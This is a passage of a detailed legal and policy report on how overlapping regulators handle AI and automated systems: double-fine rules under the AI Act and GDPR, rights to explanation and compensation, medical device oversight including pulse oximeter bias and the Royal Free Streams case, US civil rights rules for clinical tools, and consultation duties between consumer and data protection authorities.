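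Findings can still count as evidence. An employer accused of discrimination would certainly show a court that the software had passed. That might help show that the employer chose a reasonable tool, but the court would still ask whether another method would have disadvantaged fewer people. If the employer won, that wouldn't clear the software either, because the court would have judged only one employer's reasons for one job.

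Two authorities can also give orders that seem to conflict. For example, the AI Office might order a company to keep all records of how its chatbot ranked applicants, while a data protection authority wants them deleted. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that EU law requires a company to keep. The data protection authority could instead order the company to store the records and do nothing else with them. In other conflicts over personal data, data protection law usually prevails, because the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from its rules on bias testing and on experiments supervised by a regulator.

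The authorities may also disagree about whether the software is AI. Shrishak and Pénicaud expect some organisations to argue that their automated decision systems fall outside the AI Act's definition, and urge equality bodies to read the definition broadly. If the argument succeeds, the market surveillance authority can't order changes under the Act. Data protection and equality law would still apply, because neither depends on whether a decision came from a learned model or a fixed list of rules.

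### Fines and double punishment

A company that uses a practice banned by the AI Act can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches of the Act, the limits are €15 million or 3%. For smaller companies, the limit is whichever of the fixed amount and the percentage is lower. The highest GDPR fines are €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion that used software to read its workers' emotions from video could therefore face up to €140 million under the AI Act and €80 million under the GDPR, and no rule caps the total.

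The EU's Charter forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence, a principle known as *ne bis in idem*. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out how this applies to two regulators in a pair of judgments on 22 March 2022. In one of them, *bpost* (2022), Belgium's postal regulator had fined bpost, the national postal company, €2.3 million for a discriminatory rebate system (Wahl, 2022, *CJEU Clarified Duplication of Punitive Administrative Proceedings in Competition Law*). Before a Brussels court annulled that fine, the competition authority had fined the company about €37 million over the same rebates.

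The ne bis in idem protection applies if there is already a final decision on the same facts. The court's adviser, Advocate General Bobek, had also wanted to require that the two laws protect the same interest, a test that Nexus Security's *Finally achieving greater coherence for the Ne Bis in Idem Principle* calls "triple identity". On that test bpost would have lost at once, because one law dealt with discrimination between customers and the other with competition. The judges rejected the test, so companies can rely on the principle even when the two laws are very different. EU Law Analysis (2022) concludes that the protection now has the same scope in every field of EU law, which would include the AI Act and the GDPR.

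The judges then made an exception. According to the CJEU's summary, a second penalty on the same facts is allowed if clear rules make it predictable that both authorities may act and that they will coordinate. The authorities must also sufficiently coordinate their proceedings and conduct them close together in time, and the combined penalties must match the seriousness of the offences.

In the other judgment, *Nordzucker*, the German competition authority cited a telephone call as evidence in a decision fining sugar producers, and the Austrian authority then used the same call in its own case, as Elvinger Hoss' *CJEU clarifies "non bis in idem" in competition law* (2022) describes. Both authorities enforced competition law for the same purpose. The Court held that Austria could not punish the companies again if the German decision had already covered the cartel's effects in Austria, but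 could if the decision had covered only the effects in Germany.

In the emotion-reading example, suppose the data protection authority has fined the employer €30 million and the fine is final. The market surveillance authority now wants to fine the same employer. It would have to consider:

- **The company.** If it wants to fine the software provider instead, the principle doesn't apply, because the provider hasn't had a penalty yet.
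- **The penalty.** Fines of this size would almost certainly count as criminal in nature under the Charter, whatever national law calls them. An order to stop using the software is there to prevent harm, so it can come on top of a fine.
- **The facts.** Filming workers to infer their emotions is the same conduct under both laws. Keeping the recordings for too long is a separate act, and a fine for that alone would leave the market surveillance authority free to punish the use of the software.
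- **The justification.** If the facts are the same, the second fine has to meet the conditions in *bpost*.

The AI Act partly meets those conditions. Osborne Clarke's text shows that an authority setting a fine must consider fines other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct under other laws. That makes a second fine foreseeable and gives the authority a reason to reduce it. If the first fine was €30 million and the authority thought the conduct deserved €50 million in total, it could add €20 million. Article 77 requires cooperation with rights bodies, but a general duty may not be enough if the two authorities never spoke to each other.

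The employer's best argument would be that both fines serve the same aim. In *bpost*, the postal rules were meant to open up a market and the competition rules to keep it competitive, whereas the AI Act's ban on reading emotions at work protects workers' privacy and dignity, much as the GDPR does. A fine for poor risk management or missing documentation would be easier to defend, because the rules on risk management and documentation make sure products are tested before sale, which is not the GDPR's purpose.

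*Nordzucker* matters more when two countries' market surveillance authorities want to fine the same provider. The authorities apply the same law for the same purpose, so each should limit its fine to what happened on its own territory. The AI Act requires them to consider each other's fines for the same infringement. For very large online platforms, a recital in the 2026 amendment also says authorities should keep total fines under the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and other laws proportionate.

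Which penalty stands can depend on which decision becomes final first. In a 2023 case about Volkswagen's diesel emissions, the Court held that a later German criminal penalty could bar an earlier Italian fine because the German one had become final first. An employer could exploit this by quickly accepting a small GDPR fine while appealing against a larger one under the AI Act. Authorities can avoid the problem by agreeing at an early stage which of them will punish which conduct.

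### Complaints and explanations

Many people harmed by an AI system never learn enough to complain. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which people wrongly accused of fraud struggled to find out why an algorithm had flagged them.

Anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that complainants don't need a specific interest in the case. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. The Act doesn't require it to investigate, make the complainant a party or give reasons for doing nothing. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must examine each complaint and report on its progress or outcome within three months, and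 the complainant can challenge its decision in court. The data protection authority doesn't have to impose a penalty every time it finds a breach, however.

The AI Act relies on other law for most remedies, and its Recital 170 states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people whose rights an AI system harms. The Act does add one route to court. Since 27 July 2026 it has been among the laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions, in which one organisation sues for many people. This could work well against a chatbot developer, but it may not help rejected job applicants, who are probably not consumers in the legal sense.

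Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right doesn't cover decisions based on a medical device that isn't on the Annex III list.

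Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, the right to an explanation applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. The GDPR provides it for decisions based solely on automated processing, a category the Court of Justice has read widely. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 therefore mainly helps when a human made a real decision with a machine's help, such as a recruiter who read the software's 20 top-ranked applications and interviewed five of the applicants. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right is likely to have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

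An explanation is useful only if it is specific. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant can't challenge anything if she learns only that "the software assessed your experience", but if she learns that a four-year gap moved her from 15th to 60th place, she can ask an equality body whether that was lawful. Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the employer, but the provider holds the technical details, so the employer may not know how the gap affected her ranking.

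Enforcement of Article 86 is also uneven. The article isn't on the AI Act's list of duties with a fixed maximum fine, so national penalties depend on each country's law. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office fine the companies it supervises for breaking any applicable provision, whether or not it is on that list. In practice, the right also won't apply until the high-risk rules do in December 2027.

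### Compensation

The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove that an AI system caused the damage. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Apart from ordinary national liability rules, injured people have three main routes to compensation.

| | GDPR | Equality law | Product Liability Directive |
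| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | The organisation responsible for the data, or its contractor | The employer or service provider | The manufacturer, including a software developer; sometimes an importer or other seller |
| Harm covered | Financial loss and non-material harm, such as distress | Depends on national law; often financial loss and injury to feelings | Death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data |
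| What the claimant must show | A breach, damage and a link between them | Facts from which a court may presume discrimination | A defect, damage and a link between them |
| Help with proof | The organisation must prove that it wasn't responsible | The employer must disprove discrimination | Courts can order disclosure and presume a defect or a causal link |

People can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, which is unrelated to Article 82 of the AI Act. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that claimants must show actual damage, not just a breach, but that the damage needn't reach a minimum level of seriousness. If the hiring software processed thousands of applications unlawfully, the employer could therefore owe small sums to many applicants, provided each proved some harm.

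Equality law fits the rejected applicant best. The EU directives let member states choose the sanctions, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. In sex discrimination cases, countries can't cap compensation in advance, except where the employer can prove that the applicant's only loss was the refusal to consider her application, for example because she wouldn't have got the job anyway. When software rejects hundreds of people for one post, most of them fall into that category. A claimant can still insist on a ruling, because in *Braathens* (2021) the Court of Justice held that an airline could not end a race discrimination case by paying the passenger while denying discrimination.

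The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, suits a claim by a patient whose disease a diagnostic program missed. It expressly treats software as a product, which was disputed under the 1985 directive it replaces. The patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient would still have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have spared her some injury. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

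The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. A user whose doctor diagnoses severe depression after months with a defective chatbot might have a claim. According to the directive's recitals, privacy breaches and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. The older women whom the hiring software ranked too low would therefore get nothing under the directive unless the experience caused a medically recognised illness. Even then, they would have to persuade a court that hiring software can be unsafe in the directive's sense, which would be difficult.

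A product safety regulator's work can help an injured person claim damages. Courts must take account of a recall or other safety intervention by an authority when they decide whether a product is defective. They must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. An order under Article 82 of the AI Act would give the claimant only the first, weaker advantage, because the system complied with the requirements. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR makes an authority's finding binding in a later damages case, although EU law does so for final decisions by a country's own competition authority.

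Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market after that date. A patient harmed by an older program has to rely on the 1985 rules. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and if that isn't enough, the patient may be able to claim damages from the state.

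## Medical devices: safety approval, patient data and unequal performance

A hospital that buys diagnostic software has long had to satisfy two regulators. The device authority checks that the maker has shown the product to be safe, and the data protection authority can ask why the program needs the records it reads. Equality law also applies, but authorities have seldom used it against medical equipment. Medicine therefore has a longer history of divided oversight than hiring or credit, and some products have passed every check and still worked worse for some patients.

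### How medical software reaches the market

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. A separate regulation covers laboratory tests. In *Snitem* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a program that checked prescriptions for drug interactions and excessive doses could be a device even though it did not act on the body. Software that only stores records is not a device, and a general chatbot normally is not one either.

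The next step is to determine the software's risk class, which under Rule 11 of the regulation depends on the harm that a decision based on the software could cause. The examples below follow guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which the Commission and the national device authorities agree on how to interpret the law.

| Class | Harm that a decision based on the software could cause | Example | Outside check before sale |
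| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Other medical software | App that estimates fertile days for a couple who want a child | No |
| IIa | Less than serious | Program that ranks treatment options for a doctor | Yes |
| IIb | Serious deterioration, or an operation | App that detects abnormal heartbeats and informs a doctor | Yes |
| III | Death or irreversible deterioration | Program that reads scans to guide the treatment of acute stroke | Yes |

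Before Rule 11 took effect in 2021, makers put much of this software in class I and checked it themselves. Some of those products can stay on sale under the old rules until the end of 2028, as long as the maker applied to a notified body by May 2024 and does not significantly change the design.

The maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation, which is a documented case that the device works. For software, the MDCG divides this into three questions, which are whether the output is linked to the disease, whether the program computes it correctly and reliably, and whether the result holds up in the intended patients. Unequal performance should come to light when the maker answers the third question. The law requires evidence suited to the target population, and the plan for a clinical study must describe how representative the participants are. But no provision explicitly requires separate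 results for each ethnic group, so a maker can often comply with a single accuracy figure for everyone.

For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews its technical files. For most software in classes IIa and IIb, it reviews only a sample of those files, so a program can reach hospitals before anyone outside the company has read its test results.

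After sale, the maker must report serious incidents to the device authority, usually within 15 days. This "vigilance" system works well when a pump stops or a screen freezes, but badly when a program misses a disease more often in one group, because a doctor who receives a false negative doesn't know it is wrong. Makers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, but there is no rise to report if a device has performed worse for some patients since its launch.

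### What the AI Act adds to device law

The device authorities and the AI Board, where member states coordinate the application of the AI Act, jointly answered frequent questions about how the Act relates to the rules for medical devices. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced the answers in June 2025. They rest on the rule in Article 6 of the Act that AI in a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device.

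The AI Act treats most AI devices from class IIa upwards as high-risk. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary for manufacturers, points out that this does not change the device's class, so a program can be "high-risk" under the AI Act and in the second-lowest class under device law. The high-risk duties do not apply to class I software. They also do not apply to a program that a hospital builds for itself under device law's exemption for in-house devices, although it may do the same job as a certified product. Emergency triage software is an exception, because Annex III of the AI Act lists that use separately.

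Manufacturers can add the AI Act's controls to their existing quality system, technical file and monitoring after sale, provided that they fully cover the requirements of both the Act and device law. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the guidance also covers planned changes, which matter for software that its maker retrains. Under the AI Act, a change that the maker planned and the notified body reviewed at the first assessment doesn't require a new assessment, though device law may still require approval if the change is significant.

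From August 2028, the maker of the invented skin program would have to carry out a bias examination and, where appropriate, give separate results for particular groups. These are the most important additions for patients. Hospitals, as deployers, would have their own duties, such as following the instructions, assigning trained staff to oversee the system and keeping its logs. Notified bodies, which are used to engineering and clinical evidence, would also have to review the bias examination.

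### The plan to take devices out of the high-risk rules

Lawmakers may remove most of the AI Act's requirements for medical devices before they apply. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would also move both device regulations from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, which covers cars and aircraft. The stated aim of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is to simplify the rules and reduce their burden. According to *AI in Medicine*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, AI devices would stay within the Act's scope but lose its high-risk requirements, unless the Commission later wrote some of them into device law.

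Parliament tried to make the same change sooner, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) criticised amendments in two parliamentary committees that would have moved medical devices out of Section A, and warned that the devices would keep the "high-risk" label without any meaningful duties. The industry association MedTech Europe, which wanted a single set of rules, reported in May that the Council had successfully insisted on keeping both sets. The law firm Gleiss Lutz confirmed that the deal of 7 May left devices in Section A.

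The omnibus lets the Commission limit only those AI Act duties that device law already matches, and under the recitals the limits must not reduce the Act's level of protection. Device law has no explicit counterpart to the bias examination, so the Commission would have trouble lifting that duty under the present texts. A move to Section B has no such safeguard.

| | Device law alone | With devices in Section A, from August 2028 | After a move to Section B |
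| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Evidence suited to the target population | Representative data and a bias examination | Device law, plus any rules the Commission adds |
| Instructions | Target patients and remaining risks | Also results for specific groups, where appropriate | Device law, plus any rules the Commission adds |
| Hospitals | Few duties | Oversight, monitoring and logs | Few duties |
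| Rights bodies | No special access | Documents and tests through Article 77 | Little or nothing under the AI Act to request |
| Orders against a compliant device | For risks to health and safety | Also for risks to fundamental rights | For risks to health and safety |

The last two rows have had less attention than the first two. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems in Section B from nearly all of the Act, including the articles on rights bodies and on compliant systems that still present a risk. An equality body that suspected that a diagnostic program worked poorly for one ethnic group would have to fall back on its ordinary powers against the hospital.

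The strongest argument for the move is that it avoids duplication. Device makers already manage risks, keep technical files and monitor their products. A second set of paperwork would raise their costs, and hospitals would bear some of that through prices. The proposal also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new device rules, Gleiss Lutz noted. But that is a weaker duty than copying them, and the Commission could leave the gap open for years. The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) offered a sensible compromise when it asked lawmakers either to drop the move or to write the high-risk requirements and the duties of deployers into device law. The second option would give makers a single law and keep the checks on bias, though rights bodies would still need a separate provision to get the files.

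The proposal would also put some software in lower risk classes, which could have a similar effect with less debate. Any program that dropped to class I would no longer need a notified body, so it would no longer count as high-risk, even if devices stayed in Section A.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report, the key features of device law stay the same. That may be fair for device law, but the move takes away much of what the AI Act would have added. The same report says several governments supported a single framework for AI devices, while some wanted wider powers to set AI requirements in device law. Governments also questioned several other new powers that the proposal would give the Commission, and patient protection after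 a move would depend on such powers.

The device revision has become the main forum for this dispute, as Taylor Wessing (2026) expected. Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 for a text that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members include notified bodies, which are paid to carry out such checks. On 8 December the health ministers agreed their position, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position* reported. The TÜV-Verband criticised that text too, in *Medizinprodukte*, for lowering AI safety requirements.

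Both institutions therefore seem willing to ease the AI rules for devices, though perhaps not in the same way. Parliament had aimed to vote in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) gave December as the date. Parliament and the Council must then agree on one text. Until that text becomes law, devices stay in Section A.

### Pulse oximeters

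Even a medical device without AI can pass every safety check and still work worse for some patients. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining red and infrared light through the skin. Melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, absorbs some of that light. Researchers have reported since at least 1990 that the readings could be too high in people with dark skin, but hospitals kept using the devices in much the same way for everyone.

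In December 2020, Sjoding and colleagues published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They paired each oximeter reading with a direct measurement of oxygen in arterial blood taken within ten minutes. The records came from patients on extra oxygen at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2020 and from intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They counted the dangerous cases, in which the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96% while the true figure was below 88%.

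| Hidden low oxygen | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

The oximeter missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. The study used the race noted in patients' records and did not measure skin colour. It also covered only patients ill enough for a doctor to order an arterial blood test. Oxygen levels can change within ten minutes, though that would hardly explain a difference between groups. Fawzy and colleagues (2022) later found that, among patients with COVID-19, doctors recognised more slowly that Black patients qualified for oxygen-based therapies, at about 71% of the rate for White patients.

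The devices were legal because of how they were tested. Under guidance from 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected a maker to test an oximeter on at least ten healthy volunteers, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Testers usually measured accuracy by the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the oximeter's readings and the blood tests. For common finger-clip models, this error had to be 3 percentage points or less.

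Suppose eight of ten volunteers have light skin and an error of 2 points, and the other two have dark skin and an error of 5. The overall error is √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 5²), or about 2.9, so the device passes. Squaring also hides the direction of the error. An oximeter that reads 3 points too high scores the same as one that reads 3 points too low, but only the first can make a patient's oxygen level look safe when it is too low.

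The device regulators therefore saw a product that performed within its limits. Equality law could have applied to the hospitals that relied on the readings, but a rights body usually needs a complaint or statistics before it can act. A patient can't tell that her reading of 94% should have been 87%, and the figures that would have shown the pattern were stored in hospital databases as ordinary clinical records until clinical researchers assembled them.

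The British government responded with an independent review of equity in medical devices, chaired by the public health professor Margaret Whitehead and published in March 2024. The panel found extensive evidence that oximeters perform worse on darker skin, and evidence of resulting harm in American health care. It found no studies showing such harm in the National Health Service (NHS), but hardly anyone had looked for it. It recommended stricter approval standards, with enough clinical data to show accuracy for people with darker skin. The panel also covered AI devices and genetic risk scores, and expected similar problems with them.

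Regulators have so far changed their advice more than the devices. The FDA warned about the limits of oximeters in February 2021, and the British device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), issued advice for health professionals. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance under which makers would test oximeters on at least 150 people, measure their skin tone and compare the results across skin tones. Neither agency took the existing devices off the market, which is reasonable because an oximeter that is a few points out is still much better than none, and a hospital can reduce the danger by watching for a falling trend and ordering a blood test sooner.

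The AI Act would not have helped, because an ordinary oximeter contains no AI system. But an AI system could pick up the same error. One trained to predict from oximeter readings which patients will deteriorate would tend to underestimate the danger to patients with dark skin. Its maker might miss the problem by checking the predictions against the same readings.

### Streams at the Royal Free hospital

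Streams raised the opposite problem, because a rights body examined the project closely while its safety status got far less attention. Streams was a mobile app that alerted doctors when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal without prompt treatment. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built it with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals. The app applied a fixed NHS formula and used no AI.

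Under a September 2015 agreement, the trust gave DeepMind access to identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. After *New Scientist* revealed the scale of this in April 2016, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened an investigation. The trust argued that it was providing direct care, for which patients implicitly consent to sharing their records. It said the app needed everyone's data because almost anyone in hospital can develop kidney injury. The trust also wanted real records to test the app's clinical safety.

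In July 2017 the ICO found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. It found that patients would not have reasonably expected the hospital to use their records in this way, and that the trust had told them too little. It also thought 1.6 million records excessive for testing an app. Fiona Caldicott, the national adviser on patient data, had already objected that testing an app is not direct care. The ICO imposed no fine, but the trust signed an undertaking to find a proper legal basis, assess the privacy impact and commission an outside audit. It kept using Streams. The ICO directed its findings at the trust, as the data controller, and not at DeepMind, which processed the data on the trust's behalf.

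Whether the Streams app was a medical device was a separate question for the MHRA. Doctors had tried out early versions before it was registered as a class I device in August 2016. Under the rules at the time, makers assessed class I products themselves, so registration involved no independent review of whether the alerts were accurate or useful. Under Rule 11, which does not apply in Great Britain, software like this would probably belong in class IIa or higher, which requires the involvement of a notified body.

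The ICO had good reasons to look at the patient records but no reason to ask whether the alerts helped patients. Connell and colleagues (2019) later examined this by comparing the Royal Free with a hospital that didn't use the Streams app. Doctors recognised kidney injury faster with the app, but there was no immediate jump in the share of patients whose kidneys recovered, and an apparent upward trend in recovery was no longer significant when the researchers compared the two hospitals. Those results would have been useful to the ICO, because using so many records is easier to justify for a tool that clearly helps.

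The two kinds of oversight also conflicted. Safety testers want as many real cases as possible, including rare ones, while data protection law allows only the data that the purpose requires. The authorities could have resolved this early, for example by agreeing to use fewer records or pseudonyms in the test phase. But the ICO began its investigation only after the press had reported the transfer.

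The patients got no compensation. Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million for misuse of private information. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. The judges reasoned that the claim could cover everyone only if each person had suffered more than a trivial loss, and that some had not, for example patients whose records contained hardly any information.

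### The FDA and the civil rights office

In the United States, both kinds of regulator are part of the Department of Health and Human Services. The FDA deals with device makers, and the Office for Civil Rights deals with hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money. Unlike the AI Act, American law has no general procedure for the civil rights office to have the FDA obtain a maker's documents or test its product.

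Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. By mid-2025 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200 entries. A 2016 law excludes some software that advises doctors from device regulation, mainly software that analyses no images or signals and lets the doctor check the reasons for its advice. The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 to regulate fewer of these programs.

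Programs that manage care instead of diagnosing patients generally aren't medical devices, but they can also be biased. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a well-known American case, a commercial program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program used predicted costs as a substitute for need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, the program gave Black patients lower scores than White patients who were just as ill. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. In a simulation that removed this gap, the Black share of the patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

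The FDA had no role in that case, and it would have had trouble finding a fault in the usual sense, because the program predicted costs accurately for both groups. The harm came from the choice to predict costs, and the civil rights office is better placed to object to that choice.

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health care. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI as well as paper flowcharts and formulas. Since 1 May 2025, the rule has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

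The duty to search works for tools that explicitly adjust for race. A widely used formula for kidney function once raised the result for Black patients by about 16%, which made their kidneys look healthier and could delay their placement on the transplant list. A hospital that checked its formulas would find this adjustment, although American kidney specialists had already recommended dropping it in 2021. The same check would miss the cost program, because it didn't use race. The general ban could still cover the program, but someone would first have to measure the unequal results, as Obermeyer's team did.

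The civil rights office has authority over the hospital but usually not over the company that wrote the software. When it judges whether a hospital made reasonable efforts, it considers the hospital's size, whether it changed the tool, whether the developer warned it about possible discrimination and whether it has a method for evaluating such tools. A small clinic that uses a product unchanged and got no warning from the developer might therefore do very little and still comply. The FDA can question the developer, but it judges the product for its intended use and doesn't supervise which patients a clinic sends to a specialist.

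The rule was still in force in 2026, but it was weaker. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, which left the duties on decision tools in place for race, age and disability. A change in enforcement policy probably matters more. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against "disparate impact", the American term for neutral practices with unequal effects, such as the cost program. Patients can't easily enforce the rule themselves, because the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that individuals can't sue over disparate impact under the civil rights law on which Section 1557 relies for race.

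Hospitals may also find it harder to learn about their tools. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record systems have had to disclose how they built the predictive tools they supply and assessed them for fairness. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping these disclosures, saying they burden developers. If it does, hospitals will lose one of the easier sources of information that the department's own civil rights office expects them to look for.

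## Data protection and consumer authorities investigating the same service

People usually sign up for chatbots themselves, so consumer authorities, which enforce the law against misleading commercial practices, can also investigate them. A 2005 EU directive bars companies from giving false information or leaving out important facts if this would probably lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise make. Authorities have applied the directive to free services too.

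Consumer law has features of both traditions. A consumer authority protects individuals, as a rights body does, and takes account of vulnerable groups such as children. But it starts with the company's product and claims and, like a market surveillance authority, can act without an identified victim. It mainly asks whether people knew what they were getting, so a chatbot that often invents facts may comply with consumer law if its users get a clear warning.

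### When an authority needs to interpret the GDPR

In 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, restricted how Facebook combined its users' data with data from other websites and apps. It argued that Facebook was abusing a dominant position, partly because users hadn't validly consented under the GDPR. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, went to court, and the German judges asked the Court of Justice whether a competition authority could make such a finding at all. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that it could if its own case required it, but set out a procedure:

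1. The authority checks whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. It can't depart from that ruling, though it may draw its own conclusions under competition law.
2. It must consult the data protection authority if the scope of that ruling is unclear, if an investigation is under way, or if nobody has investigated and it suspects a breach.
3. The data protection authority must respond within a reasonable time and, if it has not yet ruled, say whether it will open a case.
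4. If the data protection authority raises no objection or fails to reply in time, the other authority may go ahead.

The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German and Irish data protection authorities, and none had objected. No specific EU rule required it to contact them, but the Court derived the duty from the principle of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties, under which national authorities must help each other apply EU law.

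A consumer authority that doesn't consult the data protection authority can have its decision annulled, as happened in Italy. In 2021 Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, fined Telepass, a company best known for motorway tolls, and its insurance broker €2 million over car insurance quotes in the Telepass app. The AGCM found that the companies hadn't properly told customers that Telepass received their data from insurers and used them commercially, or how it chose the "best" quote. The AGCM had consulted the communications and insurance regulators but not the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, annulled the decision in 2024 for that reason alone. The annulment covered the whole fine, although the choice of quotes had little to do with personal data.

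The AGCM appealed, and the Garante opposed the appeal. The AGCM argued that the consumer code requires it to consult only the regulators of particular sectors, such as energy or insurance, and that the judges had invented a new rule. In June 2026 Italy's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione (2026), rejected the appeal. It read the Court of Justice's principles as applying whenever another authority's work overlaps with the data protection authority's. But it decided only that the Council of State had not exceeded its powers, so its wider reading is persuasive but doesn't settle the question.

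It is also unsettled whether market surveillance authorities have the same duty. They will certainly face GDPR questions when they enforce the AI Act. The provider of a high-risk system that uses personal data must declare that the system complies with the GDPR, and an authority that doubts the declaration has to interpret the GDPR to check it. The Act also uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, and profiling rules out an exemption from the high-risk duties.

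Crespi (2026), in *Dall’ibridazione regolatoria alla leale collaborazione*, argues that the Court's 2023 reasoning on the duty to consult potentially extends to all enforcement authorities in neighbouring fields, including the Commission. That is the better view, because the duty comes from the treaties, which rank above the AI Act. Extending it would also protect companies from contradictory readings of the GDPR. The best argument against this is that the AI Act has its own provisions on cooperation with rights bodies, whereas the Court was filling a gap. But those provisions don't explain what an authority should do when it disagrees with a data protection authority about the GDPR.

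The duty would not cover most of a market surveillance authority's work. An authority can check whether the photographs used to train a diagnostic program represent the patients without deciding whether a hospital was allowed to share them. If the data protection authority has already decided that the sharing was lawful, the market surveillance authority cannot contradict that decision, but it can still find the photographs unrepresentative.

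Consultation may also be of limited use. Crespi points out that confidentiality rules often stop authorities in different fields from exchanging evidence, which can limit them to sharing general or anonymous information. The authorities' timetables differ too. The Commission consulted the Irish data protection authority when it examined Meta's offer of a choice between paying and accepting personalised advertising, but it fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms, while the Irish authority's own case was still open.

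An authority can also leave a matter to another regulator. In January 2025 the AGCM closed a consumer case against Meta about deepfakes because the Commission was already investigating essentially the same matter under the Digital Services Act.

### Claims by competitors and consumer groups

Some GDPR disputes reach a court without going through an authority. Without being asked by any user, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued Meta over how it obtained users' consent to share their data with the operators of free games on Facebook. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR lets member states allow such actions without a mandate or proof that a particular person's rights were infringed. In 2024 it confirmed that failing to inform users properly can be grounds for such an action. The German Federal Court of Justice ruled for the federation in March 2025, more than ten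 years after the case began.

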